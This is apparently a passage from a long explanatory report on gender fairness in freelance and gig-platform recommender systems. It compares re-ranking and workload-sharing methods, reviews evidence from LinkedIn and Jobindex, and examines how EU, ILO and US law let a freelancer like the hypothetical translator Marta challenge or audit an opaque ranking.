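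Other methods share out effort instead of pay. Trabelsi, Xu and Kraus (2024), in *Design a Win-Win Strategy That Is Fair to Both Service Providers*, minimise the workload of the busiest worker, measured as the share of time they are busy. If six tasks arrive every hour, and one worker needs 6 minutes for each while another needs 12, the faster worker gets four tasks and the slower one gets two, so both are busy 40% of the time.

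Giving two workers the same hours of work seems fair if both receive a salary, but if the platform pays by the task, a worker who takes twice as long earns half as much for the same time. On Mechanical Turk, this could disadvantage mothers, who face more interruptions. Hosseini and Schierreich (2025), in *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, note that minimising the largest burden is especially attractive where no money changes hands. *MMS Allocation for Chores with Item Disposals* (2026) applies similar reasoning to data labelling and proposes leaving a few tasks unassigned if that is the only way to keep everyone's burden fair, though workers who depend on those tasks for income might prefer to do them.

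A guaranteed minimum share of tasks, as in *Combinatorial Sleeping Bandits with Fairness Constraints* (2019), may suit paid crowd work better. The platform learns which workers perform well while still giving everyone some tasks, so newcomers can also build a work record. Such a guarantee need not make the platform much less efficient. In simulations for *Fair Task Allocation in Crowdsourced Delivery* (2018), a method that spread deliveries fairly still assigned 18% more tasks than random assignment did. The paper left the method's long-term effect on a real platform to future research.

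### What live platforms have tried

LinkedIn tested Det-Greedy on real recruiters in 2018. For three weeks, it showed re-ranked results to a random half of several hundred thousand users and the model's usual order to the rest. The target for each search was the gender balance among the people who met the recruiter's criteria. The share of searches with representative results rose from 33% to 95%. The less represented gender's share of the top 100 was on average about 23% below its target before re-ranking and about 1% below afterwards.

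Recruiters sent about as many messages as before and received about as many positive replies, so LinkedIn extended the change to all users of its recruiting product. This is the best evidence that a platform can re-rank people without losing clients. But Geyik and colleagues don't report whether women received a larger share of the messages or got more jobs. Recruiters on LinkedIn also mostly fill salaried positions, not freelance projects.

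*Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (Kaya and Bogers, 2026) compares the gender fairness of candidate lists made by recruiters, by a recommender, and by the two together. It analyses 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, handled between April 2023 and July 2025. The recruiters couldn't see candidates' names, photos or gender. They could look at the recommender's list first or skip it and search for themselves. The recommender's own lists were less gender-fair than those the recruiters made alone. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked at the recommendations and then searched for more candidates.

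Recruiters chose when to use the recommendations, often based on the industry or how hard the job seemed, so the vacancies themselves could explain part of the difference. Still, the finding is a reason to be careful with tools like Upwork's recruiter. A client who also searches the marketplace may find suitable people the software missed.

Prolific is a crowd work platform where people take part in paid research. According to its *Study Distribution Explained*, it tries to distribute studies evenly and may briefly send fewer invitations to people who have just completed many. This resembles max-min sharing, although Prolific publishes no figures there on how the rule affects different groups' earnings.

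Prolific also lets researchers balance their samples by gender. In *We recently went viral on TikTok*, Prolific apologised to researchers for the quality of their data and said it should make this balancing easier. This correction serves researchers but can make workers' chances less equal. If 75 women and 25 men want to join a study with ten places for each gender, each man has a 40% chance of getting in and each woman has a 13% chance.

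### Does fairness make recommendations worse?

The loss from re-ranking depends on how close the scores are. On the first Taskrabbit list, the scores are so close that Det-Greedy lowers their average, weighted by attention, by only about 0.02%. The loss would be much larger if the women's scores were far below the men's. LinkedIn found no significant loss, but adversarial training clearly made Rus and colleagues' model worse at finding people's interests.

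The usual tests of accuracy can also mislead, because they often treat past choices or the model's own scores as correct. If those choices or scores undervalue women, a fairer ranking will look less accurate even when it finds better workers. A good average can also hide bias. *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* points out that a ranking can do well on a standard measure of quality while consistently placing one group lower.

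### What if men and women want different work?

Corrections can override workers' preferences. If fewer women want to move furniture, a target based on all the platform's users will put the few who do at the top of nearly every list. In the experiment, the target was 42% women although women made up only 30% of each list, so the algorithm ran out of women before rank 10. LinkedIn avoids this by counting only people who match the search. Taskrabbit could similarly count only workers who offer help with moving.

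But this leaves in place whatever kept others from offering it. If women stopped offering it because clients never hired them, their absence lowers the target and the ranking will look fair. Recommending jobs to workers raises the same problem. Rus and colleagues' model became less responsive to what people said they wanted, so removing every trace of gender can also remove information about workers' real interests. A platform could apply adversarial training to work history and keep workers' stated interests as a separate input. It could also show everyone a few jobs outside their usual field, which would let people change their minds without losing the jobs they asked for.

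### Who needs to know a worker's gender?

Many workers may not want to tell a platform their gender, and the corrections differ in how much of this data they need. Reweighting and adversarial training require gender only for the training records, while Det-Greedy needs it for every candidate each time it builds a list. Max-min sharing between individuals doesn't need it, since it depends only on who has received the least.

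Asking workers their gender is better than guessing it. Rus and colleagues inferred gender from first names, which forced them to exclude 3% of the résumés as ambiguous and left no way to include non-binary people. A platform that asks can let workers decline and keep their answers from clients and from the model that scores workers. Jobindex shows that a company can study gender gaps while hiding gender from the people who choose candidates. The data could still be leaked or misused, so a platform that only wants to check for bias could collect it from a sample of volunteers, though they may not be typical of its workers.

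### Fair to groups or to individuals?

The man who loses third place on the Taskrabbit list scores 0.8502, and the woman who takes it scores 0.8485. He can reasonably complain that he would have kept his place if he were a woman. Some employers would agree with him. In a sample of 100 detailed comments from the experiment, 35% of participants said they preferred to treat similar people alike regardless of gender, while about 12% said they had tried to balance men and women.

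The complaint depends on the scores being right. If clients' prejudice has lowered women's scores by even 0.002, she should have been ahead of him from the start, and re-ranking treats the two more equally than the original list did. But Det-Greedy doesn't check whether prejudice affected her own score. It helps every woman who is next in line and does nothing for a man whose score is too low for some other reason.

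An algorithm can also meet a group target while some individuals get little work. If one woman gets 20 jobs and another gets none, women average ten jobs each, which may equal the men's average. Esmaeili and colleagues prove that fairness to groups and fairness to individuals can conflict. If an algorithm guarantees the worst-off group one percentage of its best possible result and the worst-off individual another, the two percentages can't add up to more than 100. This limit applies to the worst case, and on many platforms it may be possible to do well on both.

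Smaller groups make targets more precise but harder to meet. On Taskrabbit in 2015, Black women ranked higher than similar White men while White women ranked lower, so a single target for women could have favoured those who already ranked well. Combining two genders with the three races in that study gives six groups. Geyik and colleagues prove that Det-Greedy always meets its minimums with up to three groups, provided there are enough candidates, but may fail with four or more because several groups can need the same place. They also offer a version that plans ahead and always meets the minimums. But with six groups, a shortlist of three will still leave out at least half of them.

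## What does the law require, and can anyone check?

In a few EU countries, a freelancer who stops getting offers should now be able to demand an explanation from the platform. Finding out whether the platform treats a whole group worse is much harder, because usually only the platform has the records. In the United States, employment discrimination law often doesn't cover freelancers.

Suppose Marta, a self-employed translator in Milan, gets 20 invitations through a freelance marketplace one month but only 4 a month by the following season. Her ratings haven't changed, and nobody has explained the drop. Clients may need fewer translations, or the software may be ranking her lower because, since having a baby, she answers messages only in the mornings.

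### What Marta can ask the platform

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), usually called the Platform Work Directive, sets minimum rules that every member state must write into national law. Some of its rights apply only to employees, but most of its rules on algorithms also protect the self-employed.

Marta first has to show that the Directive covers her marketplace. The Directive applies to platforms that organise work using automated systems. Its preamble mentions crowdwork but excludes sites that only advertise requests or display the workers available in an area. A plain directory of translators seems to fall under that exclusion, but a tool like Upwork's recruiter looks like organising work because it picks freelancers and invites them. One could argue either way about a marketplace that has only a search box.

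If the Directive applies, the platform must tell Marta what kinds of data its system uses, which main parameters it considers and their relative importance. It must also explain how her behaviour influences the decisions. She should get this information by her first working day and before changes that affect her working conditions, and she can ask for it at any time. If she learns that reply speed counts heavily, she has a plausible explanation for the missing invitations. She still won't know where she ranks, or whether other mothers have dropped in the ranking too.

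Marta can also ask for an explanation of any decision that an automated system made or supported, and discuss it with a contact person who has the authority to deal with it. But she can't point to a decision, because the software has only placed her lower in hundreds of searches. The Directive's preamble helps her, since it extends the right to "the lack of a decision or a set of decisions". However, the article mentions only decisions, and courts can use a preamble as guidance but aren't bound by it.

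Marta would have stronger rights if the platform had restricted her account. A human must make any such decision, and the platform must give written reasons by the day it takes effect. According to the preamble, a restriction is any limit on a person's ability to work through the account, including limits on access to assignments. Marta could argue that falling from third place to fortieth amounts to a restriction. If a court agreed, the software couldn't lawfully demote her that far without a human decision. The platform would reply that clients can still find her.

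If Marta asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to answer in writing. If the decision violated her rights, the platform must correct it or, if that is impossible, compensate her. But the correction is due within two weeks of the original decision, not of her request, so the deadline could pass before she notices anything wrong.

Reviews of algorithmic decisions can matter a great deal. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing.

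Every two years, platforms must also evaluate how their automated decisions affect workers, including their equal treatment where applicable, and Marta can ask for the results. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take steps to prevent it, which may mean changing the system or switching it off. This is the closest the Directive comes to requiring an audit, but the platform evaluates itself, and the Directive doesn't prescribe a method or require separate figures for men and women.

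The Directive also bans platforms from using personal data to infer a worker's ethnicity, migration status, disability, health or religion, among other things, but the ban doesn't cover gender or age. A recommender can also disadvantage a group through proxies without inferring who belongs to it, so the ban wouldn't stop one that uses reply speed from disadvantaging carers.

### When a freelancer counts as a business

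Marta loses the Directive's rights to an explanation and a review if she counts as a "business user" under the Platform to Business Regulation. This EU law has applied since 2020 and was written for hotels and online shops as well as individuals. According to the Directive's preamble, business users are excluded because the Regulation already contains safeguards for those who are self-employed, and its rules on human review should take priority.

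Under that Regulation, a business user is someone who offers goods or services to *consumers* through an online platform for professional purposes. Marta is probably a business user if she translates birth certificates for families, but probably not if she translates contracts for law firms, in which case she keeps the Directive's stronger rights. Many freelancers do both, and the Directive doesn't specify whether a few private clients are enough to exclude someone from those rights altogether.

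As a business user, Marta would still have the right to read the main ranking parameters, and the reasons for their relative importance, in the platform's terms and conditions. The platform would also have to give her reasons if it restricted or suspended her services, and let her use its internal complaints system, unless it is small enough to be exempt from having one. But she would have no right to a personal explanation of why she dropped in the ranking. The Directive's rules on transparency, banned inferences and human decisions about accounts would still protect her.

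These safeguards may not last, because in November 2025 the European Commission proposed repealing the Regulation while temporarily keeping some provisions that other laws refer to.

### Who met the deadline?

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to adopt the Directive's rules. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so in time, according to a survey by the news site EUobserver reported in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). About ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of the Directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws giving platform workers employment status.

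The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted only three countries that had implemented the Directive, leaving out Lithuania, and eight that had not published a draft, including Germany and Denmark. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the Bundesrat, which represents Germany's federal states, had recently called on the government to produce one. *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (Stawiska, 2026) reports warnings from unions that some countries plan to use the occasion to weaken existing labour law, although the Directive forbids using it as a reason to lower protection.

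If Marta lived in Berlin, she generally couldn't enforce the Directive directly against a private company. German courts would have to interpret existing law in line with it as far as possible, and she might be able to claim compensation from the state for its delay. The EU's Court of Justice can also fine governments that adopt directives late, and in 2025 it fined Germany €34 million over a directive on whistle-blowers.

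The Directive applies to platforms based anywhere in the world, but only to work performed in the EU, so a translator in Bogotá who works for the same clients has none of these rights. Most crowd workers live in the Global South, so the law does not cover most of the people that Williams and colleagues were concerned about. It would not have covered the Latin American bidders on Nubelo either, even though most employers there were Spanish.

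### The AI Act and data protection law

The EU's AI Act regulates the software itself. It classifies several uses of AI in employment as high-risk, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* explains. These uses include recruiting or selecting people, for example by targeting job advertisements or filtering applications, and allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits. This part of the Act also mentions access to self-employment, so it could cover Marta's marketplace. A recommender that uses her reply speed and past jobs would probably be high-risk, but a program that offers each task to the next person in a queue wouldn't be.

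Companies that build high-risk systems will have to check their training data for biases, make the systems keep logs and design them so that people can oversee them. Companies that use these systems will have to keep the logs for at least six months. These duties could produce much of the evidence that is missing today, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

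The AI Act also doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. A simple booking score like Deliveroo's, which an Italian court found discriminatory, might therefore be covered by the Platform Work Directive but not by the AI Act.

Until the new duties apply, Marta can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which lets her request a copy of her data and restricts significant decisions based *solely* on automated processing. According to Wolters Kluwer, human participation may take a decision outside this rule even when an algorithm strongly influenced it, and on a freelance marketplace the client makes the final choice. But in 2023 the Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. Marta could argue the same about a ranking when clients read only the first page.

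Platforms can face large fines under data protection law. Simet and Bacciarelli report that Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million in August 2026 for firing drivers through automated systems. But a driver who has lost an account is easier to identify than a translator who is getting fewer invitations.

### A global convention that few can use yet

The translator in Bogotá might eventually benefit from Convention No. 193 of the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for labour standards. ILO members adopted it in June 2026 by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* (De Stefano, 2026) describes it as the first binding international labour standard with express rights concerning automated systems at work. The Convention covers employees and self-employed workers, online and in person, but the negotiating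 record supports the view that it excludes sites that only list jobs.

Countries that ratify the Convention must make platforms tell workers, before they start, whether automated systems monitor them or generate decisions about their work, and how far this affects their access to work. Workers can ask for a written explanation of significant decisions that harm that access. De Stefano argues that if an online worker loses visibility, the explanation should indicate whether response time, completion rates, reviews or ranking criteria played a role.

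The right to a review is narrower, applying only when a platform withholds money, suspends or deactivates an account, or ends the relationship. De Stefano reads a separate ban on discriminatory suspensions as also covering "shadow banning", where a platform hides workers without telling them. The Convention doesn't mention shadow banning, and negotiators agreed on that article in private, so there is little record of what they meant. De Stefano assisted the workers' side in the negotiations, and employers may prefer a narrower reading.

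In *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion*, Hiriyur (2026) criticises the Convention for overlooking how disadvantages combine for workers from marginalised groups. The Taskrabbit rankings show why this matters, because the results for women as a whole hid opposite results for Black and White women.

The Convention binds only countries that ratify it. Under the ILO's usual rules, a convention takes effect a year after two countries have ratified it, so this one could take effect in June 2027 at the earliest. Unions in Mauritius met the labour minister in September 2026 to press for ratification, according to BWI's *Mauritius*. In December, Simet and Bacciarelli were still urging governments to ratify.

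### Why US law often misses freelancers

If Marta lived in Ohio, she would first have to show that discrimination law protects her. The main federal laws against workplace discrimination based on sex, race, age and disability protect employees and people applying to become employees. Courts decide who is an employee largely by how much control the hiring party has over the work. A freelancer who sets her own hours and prices and works for many clients is usually an independent contractor, who can't use these laws against a client, even one who openly prefers men.

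Section 1981, an older civil rights law, does protect independent contractors because it bans racial discrimination in making contracts. But it doesn't cover gender or age, and the worker must prove that the discrimination was intentional and that she would otherwise have got the contract. A recommender that lowers Black workers' rankings because of a badly chosen proxy would probably not violate the law.

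*Mobley v. Workday* is the best-known US case about hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and was rejected every time. Workday argued that it only supplies tools and that employers make the decisions. In July 2024, a federal court in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent, because they had allegedly handed part of the screening to it. The court rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency.

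In May 2025, the court let the age discrimination claim go forward as a nationwide collective action, which other applicants aged 40 and over could ask to join. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software discriminates, but both make it harder for a software company to avoid responsibility by blaming its customers. The rulings may not help freelancers much, since the argument depends on the customer being an employer that the law covers.

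Workers also can't count on the federal government to bring such cases. In April 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases about neutral rules that harm one group more than another. Workers can still sue, and some states and cities have their own rules:

| Place | What the rule requires | Does it help freelancers? |
|---|---|---|
| New York City | A yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, with a published summary | Unclear, as it covers candidates for employment |
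| Illinois, since January 2026 | Employers must give notice of AI use and may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or postcodes as a proxy | Mostly not |
| California's civil rights rules, since October 2025 | Discrimination law applies to automated hiring, and employers must keep the data for four years | Mostly not |
| California's privacy rules, from January 2027 | Notice, access to information and, in some cases, a right to opt out | Yes, they mention independent contracting opportunities |

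California's privacy rules may be the most useful to freelancers, but they apply only when software replaces or substantially replaces a human decision, and a marketplace would argue that the client still decides. Colorado passed a broader AI law in 2024 and then postponed its start from February to June 2026 while legislators reconsidered it, so anyone relying on it should check the current version.

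Requiring an audit doesn't guarantee that anyone will see the results. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues looked for audits under New York City's rule and found them for only 18 of 391 employers. The rule lets employers decide whether their software influences hiring enough to be covered, so a missing audit doesn't prove that an employer broke the law.

### What would Marta have to prove?

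In Milan, Marta has an advantage over American freelancers because EU law bans sex discrimination in access to self-employment as well as to jobs. She also only needs to establish facts that suggest discrimination, and the other side must then prove that there was none.

Those facts are hard to get. In 2012, the Court of Justice held that a rejected job applicant, Galina Meister, had no right to learn whom the employer had hired instead, although the employer's refusal to disclose anything could count against it. An older ruling, *Danfoss* (1989), is more helpful to workers. It required a company to justify its pay system if nobody could tell how pay was set and women earned less on average across a relatively large number of employees. Marta could make a similar argument about an opaque ranking, but first she would need figures for many other workers.

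### What an outside audit needs

An auditor would need to know which jobs were available, who was eligible for each and whom the platform showed to the client. Suppose the records for Marta look like this:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Translation jobs posted | 100 | 100 |
| Jobs she was eligible for | 80 | 80 |
| Jobs for which a client saw her profile | 40 | 8 |
| Invitations | 20 | 4 |

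Demand and her eligibility haven't changed, and clients who see her profile still invite her half the time. She has lost invitations because the platform shows her to fewer clients. If the auditor had only the last row, the other explanations would be just as plausible.

This still isn't evidence of discrimination, since the platform may have demoted everyone who replies slowly. The auditor has to compare groups. Suppose clients saw eligible men for 40% of the jobs and eligible women for 30%, a ratio of 0.75. The auditor would next compare men and women with similar experience and ratings, then test whether the gap disappears when the model ignores reply speed. That test requires access to the model or someone at the company who will run it.

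The comparison also depends on which workers count as eligible. If the platform counts only workers who are online when a job arrives, it leaves out many women who are carers, and the remaining women may seem to do as well as men. An auditor should therefore see the eligibility rules and try broader definitions.

Checking is also possible only if the platform stores its lists of search results, which otherwise disappear when the client closes the page. If Marta complains after eight months, a company that keeps its logs for only six months will no longer have the records.

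### What stands in the way

Platforms often claim that their ranking is a trade secret, which is no longer a complete defence in court in the EU. The Directive requires member states to let courts order platforms to disclose confidential evidence, with measures to protect it. In a 2025 case about credit scoring, the Court of Justice held that a company claiming a trade secret must show the information to the court or authority, which then decides how much the affected person may see. Both routes depend on someone bringing a complaint, and the Directive gives no such access to researchers who want to know whether a platform is fair.

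Another EU law, the Digital Services Act, gives some researchers access to data, but only from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. LinkedIn is large enough, though freelance marketplaces are generally much smaller.

Researchers can collect data from outside the platform, as Hannák and colleagues did, or create paired profiles like those used on the Chinese job boards. Many sites' terms of service ban both. Christo Wilson, one of Hannák's co-authors, was among the researchers who challenged the US computer crime law because they feared prosecution for testing job sites with fake profiles. In 2020, a federal court ruled that merely breaking a site's terms of service in this way wasn't a crime under that law. A platform can still close the accounts or sue for breach of contract.

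Privacy is a more legitimate obstacle. A full log shows which workers each client looked at and rejected, and a worker in a small category may be identifiable even if the log omits names. An auditor can work on the company's computers and publish only figures for large groups. This protects workers better than releasing the data, but other researchers can't check the analysis.

Many platforms also don't know their workers' ethnicity or whether they have a disability, and EU law makes it difficult to ask. The GDPR gives this data special protection, and explicit consent is often the simplest basis for collecting it. But the Directive's preamble says platforms shouldn't rely on workers' consent, because people who depend on a platform may not feel free to refuse. The AI Act allows the use of sensitive data to detect and correct bias under strict conditions. The GDPR doesn't give gender and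 age the same special protection, so platforms have less excuse for not checking for bias by gender or age.

Workers could get around part of this problem by pooling their data. The Directive gives them the right to have the platform send data generated by their work, including ratings and reviews, directly to someone else. If 500 translators had theirs sent to a university and told it their gender and ethnicity, the university could compare the groups without revealing those details to the platform. But the volunteers may not be typical, and the data might not include searches in which a worker never appeared.

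### The case against full disclosure

Platforms have good reasons not to publish everything. If freelancers know exactly how much reply speed counts, some will set up automatic replies that don't help clients. Others may buy fake reviews. The freelancers with the most time to study the formula would gain the most, and Marta isn't one of them. The Platform to Business Regulation partly addresses these risks by not requiring platforms to reveal their algorithms or information that would let people manipulate search results at consumers' expense.

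Full disclosure could also let a competitor copy a ranking system that took years to develop, and workers might learn very little from it. A large model can have millions of weights, none of which explains why one translator dropped in the ranking, and the platform may replace the model next month. Small platforms would find detailed reporting expensive, which could leave the market to a few large ones.

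These are arguments against publishing the formula. They are much weaker against letting an independent auditor see it in confidence, and they don't justify hiding the results for groups, because nobody can cheat a ranking by knowing that eligible women received 25% less exposure than eligible men.

A platform could fairly object that such a figure is misleading if the women had less experience or wanted different work. It could publish the gap before and after adjusting for these differences, and list everything it adjusted for. Readers could then see whether it had adjusted for something like reply speed, which might itself be causing the gap.
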